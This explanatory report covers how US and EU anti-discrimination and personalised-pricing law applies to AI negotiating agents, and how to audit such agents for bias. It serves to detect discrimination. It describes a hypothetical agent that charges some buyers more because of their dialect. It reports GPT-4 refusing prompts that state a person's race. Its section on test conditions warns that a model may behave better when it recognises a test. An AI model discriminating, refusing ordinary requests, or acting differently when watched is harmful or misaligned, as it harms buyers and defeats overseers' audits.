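The broadest rule for sales is 42 U.S.C. 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866. It gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". Congress made clear in 1991 that this right extends to the terms of a contract and that the rule binds private firms, so it covers the sale of a bicycle or a car as well as a supply contract. But the Supreme Court requires proof of intentional discrimination, and in *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020) it held that race must also be a but-for cause. In a price case, this means the buyer must show that she would have got the better price if she had been of another race.

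Section 1981 covers race, including ancestry and ethnic characteristics, but not sex. The public-accommodations part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 doesn't list sex either, and it mainly covers hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment. As a result, no general federal statute stops a shop from charging women more than men for a bicycle.

Credit, housing and jobs have their own statutes, which cover sex as well as race.

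| What the parties negotiate | Main federal law | Can a claimant win by proving an unequal effect, without intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Goods or supplies | 42 U.S.C. 1981 (race only) | No |
| A loan | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Not under the regulation in force since July 2026, which is under challenge in court |
| A home | Fair Housing Act | Yes, under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling |
| A job or salary | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Yes, under the statute as amended in 1991 |

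The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 first covered sex and marital status. According to the legal group Democracy Forward (2026), Congress later added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, among other grounds. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) notes that the Act covers business loans as well as consumer loans.

For decades, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognised an "effects test" (disparate impact). On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule removing the test, effective July 21. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the bureau had never before said the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims, and that most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change.

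Fair-housing groups and two other organisations sued in May to overturn the rule. They did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The outcome is open because judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. However, Consumer Finance Monitor argues that the Supreme Court may well side with the bureau, since the Act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims.

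The change matters for automated lending. Mukherjee and Chang cite research by Bartlett and colleagues, who found that algorithmic lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers higher rates than similar white borrowers even when no loan officer was involved. The 2015 case against Honda's finance company also relied on differences in average markups. A claimant with only such averages would now find it much harder to win under the credit statute.

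*Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) still allows disparate-impact claims in housing. The Supreme Court required a clear causal link between the defendant's policy and the disparity, so a claimant who finds a gap in rents must also trace it to something such as the agent's concession rule. In January 2026, the U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed deleting its own disparate-impact regulations, but doing so would not overturn the Court's ruling.

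Title VII covers pay as well as hiring at employers with at least 15 workers. The Equal Pay Act of 1963 goes further on sex discrimination. A woman need only show that a man was paid more for equal work, and the employer must then justify the gap by seniority, merit, output or another factor besides sex. Courts have disagreed about whether a man's harder bargaining counts as such a factor, which is a problem for any firm that lets an AI system negotiate salaries. The system's developer may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could sue a software vendor as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools.

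Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025 directed them to give such enforcement low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission closed its pending disparate-impact charges that September. The order did not change any statute, so tenants, job applicants and employees can still sue, but they have to pay for the statistical analysis themselves.

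### State rules on prices by sex

Some states fill part of the gap in federal law on sex discrimination in pricing. Section 51.6 of California's Civil Code, which dates from 1995, bans businesses from charging men and women different prices for similar services, unless the difference reflects the time, difficulty or cost of the work. It would cover the repair shops that quoted women more than men for the same radiator job.

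Two newer laws, New York's General Business Law 391-u (in force since September 2020) and California's Civil Code 51.14 (in force since January 2023), ban the so-called pink tax, in which substantially similar products are priced differently because one is marketed to women and the other to men. They would cover a pink bicycle that costs more than an otherwise identical blue one, but they do not clearly cover an agent that sells a bicycle to a man for $130 and would have sold it to a woman for $145.

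A Californian buyer could sue under the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which guarantees equal treatment in all business establishments. In *Koire v. Metro Car Wash* (1985), the state's supreme court used the act to strike down "ladies' day" discounts. Damages start at $4,000 per offence, even for a $15 overcharge. However, since *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors XIV* (1991), claimants have generally had to prove intentional discrimination.

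### The European Union

European law makes it easier to challenge an unequal effect. Directive 2000/43/EC bans discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in goods and services available to the public, including housing. Directive 2004/113/EC does the same for sex. Both are already in effect through member states' national legislation.

The two directives cover direct discrimination, which resembles disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the seller has a legitimate aim and the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Once a claimant presents facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the seller must prove there was none.

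The Court of Justice has applied these rules to indirect markers of ethnicity. In *CHEZ* (C-83/14, 2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district and at a normal height elsewhere. The court held that this could be direct or indirect discrimination, and that a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma could also complain. In *Test-Achats* (C-236/09, 2011), which Liu and Sun (2025) mention in *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers*, the court ruled against insurance prices based purely on sex. The ruling ended such pricing for new contracts from December 21, 2012, although insurers had statistics to support it.

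A buyer still has to find the initial evidence of discrimination. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), which concerned a rejected job applicant, the court held that she had no right to see the employer's file on the person it hired, but that a judge could count the employer's refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination.

Traders who sell at a distance must also tell consumers if automated decision-making personalised the price. Article 6(1)(ea) of the Consumer Rights Directive has required this since May 28, 2022. It does not require traders to explain which data mattered or whether the price went up, and it does not cover prices that change only with market demand.

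The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those used for recruitment, creditworthiness, and pricing in life and health insurance. An agent that sells bicycles does not count as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, so the developer of an agent that negotiates salaries would probably have to check its transcripts. Most of these duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest, so developers should check which date applies.

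Two other parts of the Act do cover ordinary sales. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. Paying a few extra dollars for a bicycle is very unlikely to count as significant harm. Since August 2, 2026, the Act has also required that people be able to tell they are dealing with a machine.

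### Rules on personalised prices in the United States

American rules on personalised pricing deal mainly with the use of personal data, regardless of which group the buyer belongs to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, set out its position in its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (August 19, 2026). The FTC says it has no authority to ban personalised pricing outright. But where consumers reasonably expect a price not to depend on their personal data, it considers secret personalisation likely to be unfair or deceptive under Section 5 of the FTC Act. It says the seller should disclose that the price is personalised, on what basis, and from what types of data. Telling customers only that a price was "specially selected" for them would not be enough.

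The FTC's examples include a hotel that charges a guest more because data suggest the guest is travelling to a funeral, and a shop that charges recent crime victims more for security cameras. The FTC takes no position on whether a fully disclosed personalised price could still be unfair. The comment period ran until September 25, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). Even in final form, the statement would not be binding, and the FTC would have to prove a breach of existing law in each case. The FTC is also still gathering facts, and on October 28 it ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to hand over information about their practices (FTC, 2026).

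The New York State Senate's *Section 349-A* (2025) requires sellers who use an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set a price to state "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" next to it. The requirement took effect on November 10, 2025. Before a court can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, the state's attorney general must send the seller a warning with a deadline to fix the problem. Insurers and many financial institutions are exempt.

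The New York law could apply to much automated haggling. It defines personal data as anything that someone could reasonably link to a specific consumer or device, and a message or offer from a buyer's account seems to fit. The law has no exception for haggling, so read literally, it may require the notice beside every counteroffer from a bargaining agent, including one that treats everybody alike.

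Other states have gone beyond disclosure, but as of December 2026 only Maryland has a ban on personalised consumer prices in force. Since October 1, its large food shops and grocery-delivery services have not been allowed to use personal data to charge an individual more for untaxed food. Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) quotes another clause, which bars these businesses from using data that identify a protected characteristic, even "by implication", if the effect is to deny a customer an advantage that others get. The clause applies regardless of intent and to any consumer good these businesses sell, so it would cover bicycles sold by a supermarket but not by a bicycle shop. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a business that fixes the problem within 45 days avoids a penalty.

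Connecticut's rules cover retailers of all kinds and start on July 1, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a survey of state laws as of September 2. Future of Privacy Forum gives February 1, from an earlier act that the legislature later revised. New Jersey's ban covers groceries and starts on August 1, 2027. Unlike the laws in Maryland and Connecticut, it lets customers sue, for up to three times their loss.

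New York's legislature passed a much wider ban, the One Fair Price Act, on June 4, 2026, which would replace the disclosure rule. Businesses could face penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $20,000 for each later one. By September 2, the bill had not reached the governor. In November, the New York City Council approved its own ban, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

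### A bicycle agent that responds to dialect

Suppose a bicycle shop's agent settles at $145 with buyers who write in a dialect used mostly by Black customers, and at $130 with everyone else. The agent was not given any buyer's race, but it learned from old transcripts in which sellers conceded less to people who wrote in that dialect.

A Black buyer who paid $145 could sue under Section 1981, and might find a good comparator, someone who made the same offers in standard English and paid $130. She would have difficulty proving intent. If the shop deliberately used dialect as a proxy to charge Black customers more, it broke the law. But here the system picked up the pattern in training, and the shop can reply that no one chose it. The shop can also point out that white buyers who use the dialect pay $145 and Black buyers who don't use it pay $130. A court may accept this distinction between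 dialect and race. In *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that an employer's ban on dreadlocks was not race discrimination, because a hairstyle can be changed.

The buyer could argue that the original sellers discriminated on purpose and that the agent carries on their practice. It is uncertain how courts would treat that argument. Her case is stronger if the shop tested the agent, found the gap and kept it for the profit, but knowing about the gap is not the same as intending to discriminate. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that intentional discrimination requires acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it.

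The result could change if the agent behaved the same way but sold a different product. If it rented out flats, the buyer could rely on the price gap itself, and the landlord would have to justify it. The buyer could then propose an agent trained to ignore dialect as the less harmful alternative. If the agent arranged loans, she would again have to prove intent unless the court overturns the new credit rule.

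A European shop would be more likely to be liable. Dialect is an apparently neutral criterion, so the buyer would need to show only that its use puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. In *CHEZ*, the court listed language among the markers of an ethnic group. But in *Jyske Finans* (C-668/15, 2017), it held that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin, so a dialect that marks only a region would probably not count. If the link to ethnicity holds, the shop must show that the practice is a necessary means to a legitimate aim, and the fact that these customers concede more is unlikely to satisfy that test.

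The shop would probably also have to print the notice in New York and, in Europe, tell online customers that an automated process had personalised the price. Neither notice would mention dialect, so the buyer still wouldn't know what to complain about. She would learn more under the FTC's proposal, because the FTC would expect sellers to name the basis for the price and the data used. Disclosure does not make a discriminatory price lawful, and New York's statute expressly leaves other liability in place.

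### Buyers who cannot be identified

Buyers could avoid the problem by hiding who they are, as some people already do. Liu and Sun mention Black homeowners whose valuations rose sharply after they asked white friends to pose as the owners during appraisals. Mukherjee and Chang argue that AI agents could make such concealment routine. In their example, an agent buys a sensitive book for someone by ordering through an account it controls, paying with a single-use card and having the parcel sent to a locker, so the shop never learns who the customer is.

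A buyer's agent can withhold the buyer's race and the usual proxies for it, such as name, address and purchase history. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the seller then cannot discriminate, even if it wants to.

They then argue that the same anonymity makes discrimination almost impossible to prove. A claimant under *McDonnell Douglas* must show what the seller knew about her, but the seller knew nothing, and her comparator is another anonymous agent. A disparate-impact claim requires outcomes for each group, and a shop that deals only with agents has no record of anyone's group. Under *Iqbal*, the claimant must plead facts before she can get the firm's records, but the facts she needs are in those records. Anonymity also defeats programmes meant to help a group, such as contracts reserved for minority-owned firms, because they depend on identifying its members.

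The loss of proof of disparate treatment matters mainly when the buyer's identity is only partly concealed, because complete concealment would leave no disparate treatment to prove. Mukherjee and Chang concede that a device's technical fingerprint, payment details, a delivery address or links between sessions can reveal who the buyer is. Haggling can also reveal her dialect if her agent passes on her own sentences. The seller's program could then respond to her dialect while its records showed only anonymous customers.

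Disparate impact can persist even when buyers are completely anonymous, for example if one group tends to have weaker agents. Mukherjee and Chang are right that the shop's records would not reveal this, but they overstate the problem when they claim that nobody could assemble the data. Buyers know their own race and what they paid, so a consumer group could collect those facts from volunteers. Agent providers could also record them in the audit trails that Mukherjee and Chang propose, which providers would release only on a judge's order.

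Access is a more serious limit, because the first users of such agents will probably be wealthy and technically skilled, and sellers can keep profiling everyone else. Mukherjee and Chang therefore suggest funding the agents publicly or requiring large platforms to offer them free. Sellers may also refuse to deal with the agents. Current law presumably allows this, since a private business can generally set its own terms. But Mukherjee and Chang compare demanding that every customer be identifiable to the pass laws that once forced free Black Americans to carry papers.

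## Testing a negotiating agent for discrimination

A developer can test a negotiating agent by having it sell the same bicycle thousands of times to invented buyers who differ only in a demographic cue. Researchers use the same paired test on human dealers, but it is cheaper to run on software. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu et al., 2026) tested models on hiring, lending and medical decisions, and 1,080 decisions by Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about $2.20. A negotiation costs more because it takes several messages instead of one, but a small firm could still afford a few thousand negotiations.

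The test shows whether the agent treats people differently because of the cue. It cannot detect a rule that applies to everyone but gives one group worse results, because the invented buyers all bargain in the same way. The tester needs records of real customers to find such a rule.

### Choosing the cue

A test buyer can reveal their group by stating it ("I'm 70 and want something easy to ride"), giving a name or writing in a dialect. Stating it is unambiguous, and for age or disability it is often the only practical cue. But few people state their race while haggling, and developers train chat models to be careful when someone does. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) note in *What's in a Name?* that GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt gave a person's race. An agent may therefore be more careful with a test buyer who states their race than with real buyers, who rarely do.

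Names are a more natural cue than explicit labels, since most sales platforms show them. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, stated the patient's race and sex in one version of each medical case and gave only a name in the other. If a gap between groups appears with names but not with labels, the labels may be triggering more cautious answers.

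Pronouns work best when someone describes a third person, as in "she needs it by Friday", so they suit tests of agents that give advice. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) stated the job candidate's gender in their first experiment and used first names with matching pronouns in the second.

Dialect is the hardest cue to use because it changes the message itself. Both versions of the message have to contain the same offer and the same reasons. People who speak the dialect should check the wording, since a clumsy imitation would only show how the agent handles odd English. Testing dialect is worthwhile if the agent never sees names, because it still sees how a buyer writes.

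A tester needs more than one name for each group, because names like Emily and Lakisha differ in more than the race that people associate with them. For *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (2023), Crabtree, Kim and colleagues had 4,026 people in the United States rate 600 full names. Respondents thought people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with white names, and that people with Hispanic names were about 20 percentage points less likely to be citizens. Names may also hint at religion, nationality and age, according to *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models* (2024). The 2023 ratings do not cover age, but a tester can use birth records to find when a first name was popular.

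With such ratings, a tester can pick Black and white names that suggest similar incomes, which makes any remaining gap easier to attribute to race. But these names may be unusual for their group, and real buyers' names can suggest class as well as race. It makes sense to use typical names in the main test and matched names in a follow-up, to see how much of any gap comes from perceived class.

Salinas and colleagues used 40 names and compared the average result for each, to check that a few names did not account for the whole gap. Morla and colleagues used five names per group, which they concede is too few to separate the effect of a name from the effect of a group.

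### Does the agent notice the cue?

A test that finds no gap is weak evidence of equal treatment if the agent did not recognise the user's group from the cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) measured how often models recognised a user as Black from indirect cues. With names, GPT-5.2 did so in 8.6% to 35.6% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 4.7% to 11.2%. With dialect, the rates were 9.7% and 14.5% respectively, and with clues in the conversation they were below 2%.

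The tester can run the same check by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to guess who wrote the buyer's messages. A low score is a warning, but it does not prove that the cue has no effect. A model may decline to guess someone's race and still insist on a higher price after reading the name. The tester should also confirm that the cue reaches the model, because some systems remove account names first.

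The tester can check the rest of the procedure by planting a bias. They instruct a copy of the agent to ask for $10 more from buyers whose names come from one list, then run the full test to see whether the gap appears in the results. Morla and colleagues added a large known disparity in this way and confirmed that their method detected it.

### Choosing the counterpart

The simplest counterpart is a scripted buyer who opens at $90, moves to $105, $115, and then $125, and leaves if the seller still wants more. Every buyer follows the same script, so any difference in the agent's behavior must come from the cue or from chance.

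*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more flexible version. Its simulated counterpart has a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a bargaining style, and chooses each move by a fixed rule based on these and the offers so far. The wording of its messages does not affect the prices it commits to. Zhang and colleagues designed it to diagnose bargaining skill, and they object to using a language model as the counterpart because the result then mixes the behaviour of two models. This objection is more serious for a discrimination test, because a model told to play Emily may concede sooner than the same model told to play Daniel, and the tester would blame the seller for a gap that the buyer created.

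A rigid script can miss differences that build up over several turns. Suppose the agent opens at $165 and the buyer at $90. In each round, the agent gives up 10% of the remaining gap with men but 8% with women, and every buyer then raises the offer by 20% of what is left. The agent's first concession is $7.50 to men and $6 to women, a difference of $1.50. If both sides continue until they meet, men pay about $138 and women about $142. A test that stopped after one reply would miss more than half of that final price difference. A script whose offers never respond to the agent's would also get the final difference wrong, and no script can show whether a cold reply would discourage a real buyer enough to leave.

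One solution is to test first with scripts that follow a rule like the one above, then repeat the test with a language model as the buyer. To keep the buyer model's own bias out of the results, the tester can hide the name from it and have a small program insert the name into its messages before they reach the seller.

Simulated buyers may still be poor stand-ins for people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries ask a GPT-4o agent to handle shopping tasks, such as changing or returning an order, and compared the results with those of simulated customers. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulated success rates were off by an average of 20.3 percentage points for AAVE speakers, compared with 11.7 for Standard American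 English speakers. The simulated customers were also more polite than the real ones and asked more questions.

The choice of simulator also affected the agent's success rate. On the full set of retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Testers who use simulated buyers should therefore have more than one model play them. It is also worth having some real people bargain with the agent before release, including speakers of any dialect the test is meant to cover.

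### Randomising and swapping roles

A computer should draw the name at random for each negotiation and mix the groups throughout the test. If all the men bargain on Monday and all the women on Tuesday, the effect of a model update on Monday night will look like sex discrimination. The test should also use several items and scripts, since a single item or script may produce an unusual result.

In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had each model play both sides of a deal, such as landlord and tenant, and move both first and second. They averaged the results so that neither the role nor the first move favoured one model. They also removed all mention of gender. A discrimination test can keep these controls but restore the mention of gender and vary only that.

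Averaging prices across roles can hide discrimination. If an agent charges women $7 more than men when it sells and pays them $7 less when it buys, the average price is the same for both sexes. The tester has to convert prices into each person's gain before combining the roles.

It also helps to analyze separately the negotiations that the agent opened, because the buyer's bargaining can't have affected its first price in those. Overall, who opens may hardly matter. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, models reached a deal 98.4% of the time when the buyer opened and 99.4% when the seller did, in about three rounds either way.

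Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same buyer can get different prices on two runs. Young and Matthews gave both members of each pair the same random seed, the number that determines these choices, which removes some of the random variation. Many commercial services don't let users set a seed. Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical replies. Morla and colleagues sent one request three times at that setting to a model on their own machine and got two different decisions. The tester therefore needs to repeat some negotiations unchanged to learn how much prices vary by chance.

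### What to record

For each negotiation, the tester should record the opening offer, every concession, whether the two sides reached a deal, the price, any extras such as a spare lock, and the number of turns. The number of turns matters because a buyer who gets the usual price after twice as many messages has still had worse service.

The agent can also disadvantage someone through what it discusses. Besides the target salary, Born and colleagues recorded the width of the salary range that each model suggested and how it ranked 25 terms to negotiate, from share options to parental leave. Morla and colleagues counted how often a model requested more information before deciding. A similar count would reveal a seller's agent that asks only some buyers to prove they can pay.

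To measure tone, the tester can adapt the questions that Binkyte took from workplace research. Raters score the other side from 1 to 5 on politeness, respect, avoiding dismissive remarks, and giving a clear and honest explanation. The tester should remove names from the transcripts, or the raters' own biases will affect the scores. Dialect is almost impossible to remove, so in tests for dialect bias the raters might see only the agent's messages.

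Davidson and colleagues asked each model to keep private notes on which offers it would accept and which it predicted the other side would accept. In a discrimination test, notes like these could show whether the agent predicts that some buyers will accept higher prices than others. But the notes may not reflect what determined the agent's offers, and writing them may change how it bargains, so collecting them in a separate run is safer.

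The program that extracts outcomes from the chats can get them wrong. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated an earlier test of negotiating models and found a fault in its code. When a model failed to make a readable final offer, the program used the model's last readable offer, which inflated the number of deals. In a discrimination test, the program may fail to read one dialect more often than another. The tester should count these failures by group and read a sample of them.

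### The deals that never happened

The most common error is to compare only completed deals. Suppose that every buyer would pay up to $160 for the bicycle, and that 90% of the men but only 70% of the women reach a deal. If the men and women who buy it both pay $130 on average, comparing prices will miss the difference in how often they reach a deal.

Zhang and colleagues express a negotiator's expected gain as the chance of a deal multiplied by the average gain per completed deal. Here, each completed deal is worth $160 − $130 = $30 to the buyer, and a buyer who leaves without the bicycle gains nothing.

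| | Price paid | Gain per deal | Chance of a deal | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | $130 | $30 | 90% | $27 |
| Women | $130 | $30 | 70% | $21 |

Women gain $6 less on average. They would lose the same amount if they reached a deal as often as men but paid $136.67.

Davidson and colleagues report average payoffs both for games that ended in agreement and for all games, and the choice can reverse a comparison. In their two-issue games with room for cooperation, models scored between 0 and 1. Against other models, GPT-4 averaged 0.62 in games that ended in agreement and Claude 2 averaged 0.55. Across all games, GPT-4 scored lower than Claude 2, 0.21 to 0.25, because it reached agreement less often. Both models are old, but the same reversal can happen with any agent.

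In a test with invented buyers, the tester sets the limits, so they can calculate these gains exactly. The main measure should be the expected gain over all negotiations, including those that failed. Prices and deal rates help explain where a gap comes from.

Salinas and colleagues warn that discarding chats that produced no usable answer can also bias the results considerably. Only 0.04% of their answers were missing, and they filled the gaps with the median answer for the same race and gender. That method would be risky too if many answers were missing, since the agent may have refused the people it would have treated worst.

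### How many negotiations are enough?

The tester first decides how small a gap is worth finding. Suppose it is $3 on the bicycle, and prices vary with a standard deviation of $20. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the number of negotiations needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 3² ≈ 697

This assumes that every negotiation is independent, but those under the same name are not quite independent, because the agent may respond to something about that particular name. If the tester runs m negotiations per name and prices under the same name have a correlation of ρ, the required number of negotiations grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With 35 negotiations per name and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.68, so each group needs about 1,171 negotiations, spread over 34 names.

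Even a correlation of 0.02 limits how much repetition can help. More negotiations with Emily give a better estimate of what Emily pays, but no information about other women's names. With 100 names per group, reaching 80% power would take eight negotiations per name, or 800 per group. With 20 names, it would take about 113 per name, or 2,260 per group. With fewer than 14 names per group, no number of repeats would be enough.

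Pairing reduces the number of negotiations needed. If the man and the woman in each pair have the same script, item and seed, and their prices have a correlation of 0.5, about 349 pairs give the same precision as 697 unpaired negotiations per group. Pairing does not reduce the number of names needed, because the differences between names remain.

Comparing deal rates requires a separate sample size calculation. Detecting a difference between 90% and 70% takes about 59 negotiations per group, but detecting one between 90% and 85% takes about 680. Neither figure accounts for variation among the names used.

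### Estimating the gap

The simplest sound method is to average the results for each name and compare the 34 averages for women's names with the 34 for men's. The uncertainty then correctly depends on how much the names differ from each other. A regression with standard errors clustered by name does much the same and can also adjust for the item, the script and who opened the negotiation.

The choice of cluster can change the conclusion. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) examined how much swapping one name for another changed the scores in a search system, and whether the change was larger when the names suggested different races. In one data set, clustering by pairs of names gave a borderline p-value of 0.049, while clustering by profession gave one below 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were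 no real difference.) Testers should choose the clustering method in advance. For a test based on names, the natural cluster is the name.

Another option is to shuffle the group labels among the names thousands of times and count how often the shuffled labels produce a gap as large as the real one. Morla and colleagues shuffle labels within each set of otherwise identical cases, and prove that this version is valid without any assumption about the distribution of the noise.

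They also describe a mistake in their first draft. They measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores among six groups and divided it by the difference between two identical runs. The ratio was about 2.4, which they took for substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are, on average, further apart than two random numbers. If the agent treats everyone alike and its prices follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20, two runs differ by $23 on average, while the highest and lowest of six differ by $51. That gives a ratio of 2.25 without any discrimination. A fair comparison would use the gap between the highest and lowest of six identical runs.

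### Many comparisons

Checking many outcomes raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor runs 18 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, a fair agent has about a 60% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

The Bonferroni correction, which Born and colleagues used for their 25 negotiable terms, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. This makes false alarms rare but can miss real gaps. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% divided by the number of tests, the second with twice that figure, and so on. The largest p-value below its threshold counts as a finding, along with every smaller one. On average, no more than about 5% of the findings should then be false.

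With these invented results for one cue, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0083 throughout:

| Outcome | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Opening offer | 0.001 | 0.0083 |
| Final price | 0.012 | 0.0167 |
| Expected gain | 0.021 | 0.0250 |
| Number of turns | 0.040 | 0.0333 |
| Deal rate | 0.300 | 0.0417 |
| Tone | 0.600 | 0.0500 |

With the Bonferroni correction, only the gap in opening offers remains significant. With Benjamini–Hochberg, the gaps in price and expected gain do too. For a first screening, missing a real gap is usually the worse error, so Benjamini–Hochberg is a sensible default. A tester who intends to accuse a firm publicly might prefer Bonferroni.

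Deciding which comparisons to group together when correcting for multiple testing is partly a matter of judgement. Morla and colleagues published three counts of significant results: four with the grouping they settled on, six with the one they had originally planned, and three with a stricter correction. Writing down the grouping before the test leaves researchers less room to choose one that gives a convenient result.

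### Before declaring that there is no bias

A small test can miss a real gap, so a claim that the agent treats two groups alike needs an equivalence test. The tester first sets a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and then checks whether the data rule out a larger gap in either direction.

Suppose the margin is $3 and women pay $1 more on average. With 697 negotiations per group, and leaving aside the allowance for names, the 90% confidence interval runs from −$0.76 to $2.76. (The level is 90% because the method uses two tests, each at 5%.) The interval lies within $3 of zero, so the tester can conclude that any gap is probably smaller than the margin. With only 150 negotiations per group, the interval runs from −$2.80 to $4.80. The ordinary test would again find no significant gap, but the data are compatible with women paying almost $5 more.

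Showing equivalence takes slightly more data. If there is no gap, about 760 negotiations per group give an 80% chance of showing that any gap is smaller than $3. With the same allowance for names, this rises to about 1,280 per group.

Young and Matthews tested models for discrimination in medical decisions. The models' pain ratings for different patients were equivalent within one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Their first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models prescribed a strong opioid, so they report "no detected difference, not proof of none". A test of a negotiating agent might similarly give firm evidence on opening offers and weak evidence on deal rates.

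Setting the margin requires a judgement about fairness, which statistics cannot provide. A $3 margin is 5% of the bicycle's $60 surplus, and many people would accept that in a single sale. The margin should be smaller relative to the price for an agent that makes a million sales or one that sells houses. The tester has to set it before seeing the data, because almost any agent passes if the margin is wide enough.

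### When the results do not carry over

The results of a careful test apply to the system as the tester ran it, with its particular instructions and settings. Young and Matthews compared 24 configurations of 17 models. Across configurations, the share of replies that gave the same reference patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, a far larger difference than any between patients. Young and Matthews recommend testing each configuration that users will encounter.

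Small changes in wording can matter as much as a change of model. When Davidson and colleagues told GPT-4 which round of the negotiation it was in, its rate of agreement rose by almost half. Salinas and colleagues found that gaps between names shrank or grew depending on what the prompt said about the item or person. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed from one negotiation game to the next. Young and Matthews cite an audit of hiring, lending and triage in which asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as the names did.

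The tester should use the live system's instructions, try several phrasings of the buyer's messages, and repeat the test after every change of model or prompt. An average over several models is a poor substitute for testing the live system. Born and colleagues found a gap in salary advice ten times as large in one model as in another, and they warn that the pooled figure depends on how the models are weighted.

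A model may also behave better because its situation looks like a test. A stated race, a perfectly regular script and an instruction to "reply only with a number" are signs that no real buyer is present. Morla and colleagues sent each decision as a separate request, so the model never received the same profile under two names. A tester of bargaining agents can easily do the same, and can use real advertisements, ordinary typing errors and the software that customers use. If the model writes out its reasoning, the tester can search it for remarks about tests and see whether the gap differs where they appear. This search will miss cases where the model responds to signs of a test without mentioning them. The best check is to compare the agent's openings and concessions in the test with those in its conversations with customers.

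### Testing real conversations

Morla and colleagues describe their benchmark as a pre-release screen that cannot replace an audit of real decisions. A firm's logs show what customers experienced, including the effects of their different ways of bargaining, but most logs don't record anyone's race or sex.

One method that doesn't require this information is to take a real conversation up to the point where the agent is about to make an offer, change the buyer's name, and have the agent write its next message several times under each name. If Daniel gets $140 and Emily gets $146 after the same messages, the name caused the difference. This combines real wording with a controlled comparison, but it covers only one turn, because the buyer's next message was a reply to the original offer and may not fit the new one.

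To compare the prices real customers from different groups paid, the firm can survey a sample of customers about which group they belong to and assure them that the agent will never see their answers. Customers who reply may differ from those who don't, so it helps to check whether respondents and nonrespondents paid similar prices.

The alternative is to infer group membership. For race in the United States, a common method combines the buyer's surname with the place where the buyer lives. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and 40% to group A, and that a neighbourhood is home to 3% of all members of B and 1% of all members of A. The probability that a buyer with this surname who lives there belongs to B is

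0.6 × 3% / (0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 1%) ≈ 82%

The formula assumes that, within each group, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated. US authorities used this approach in the 2015 case against Honda's finance company because car lenders generally may not ask for a borrower's race.

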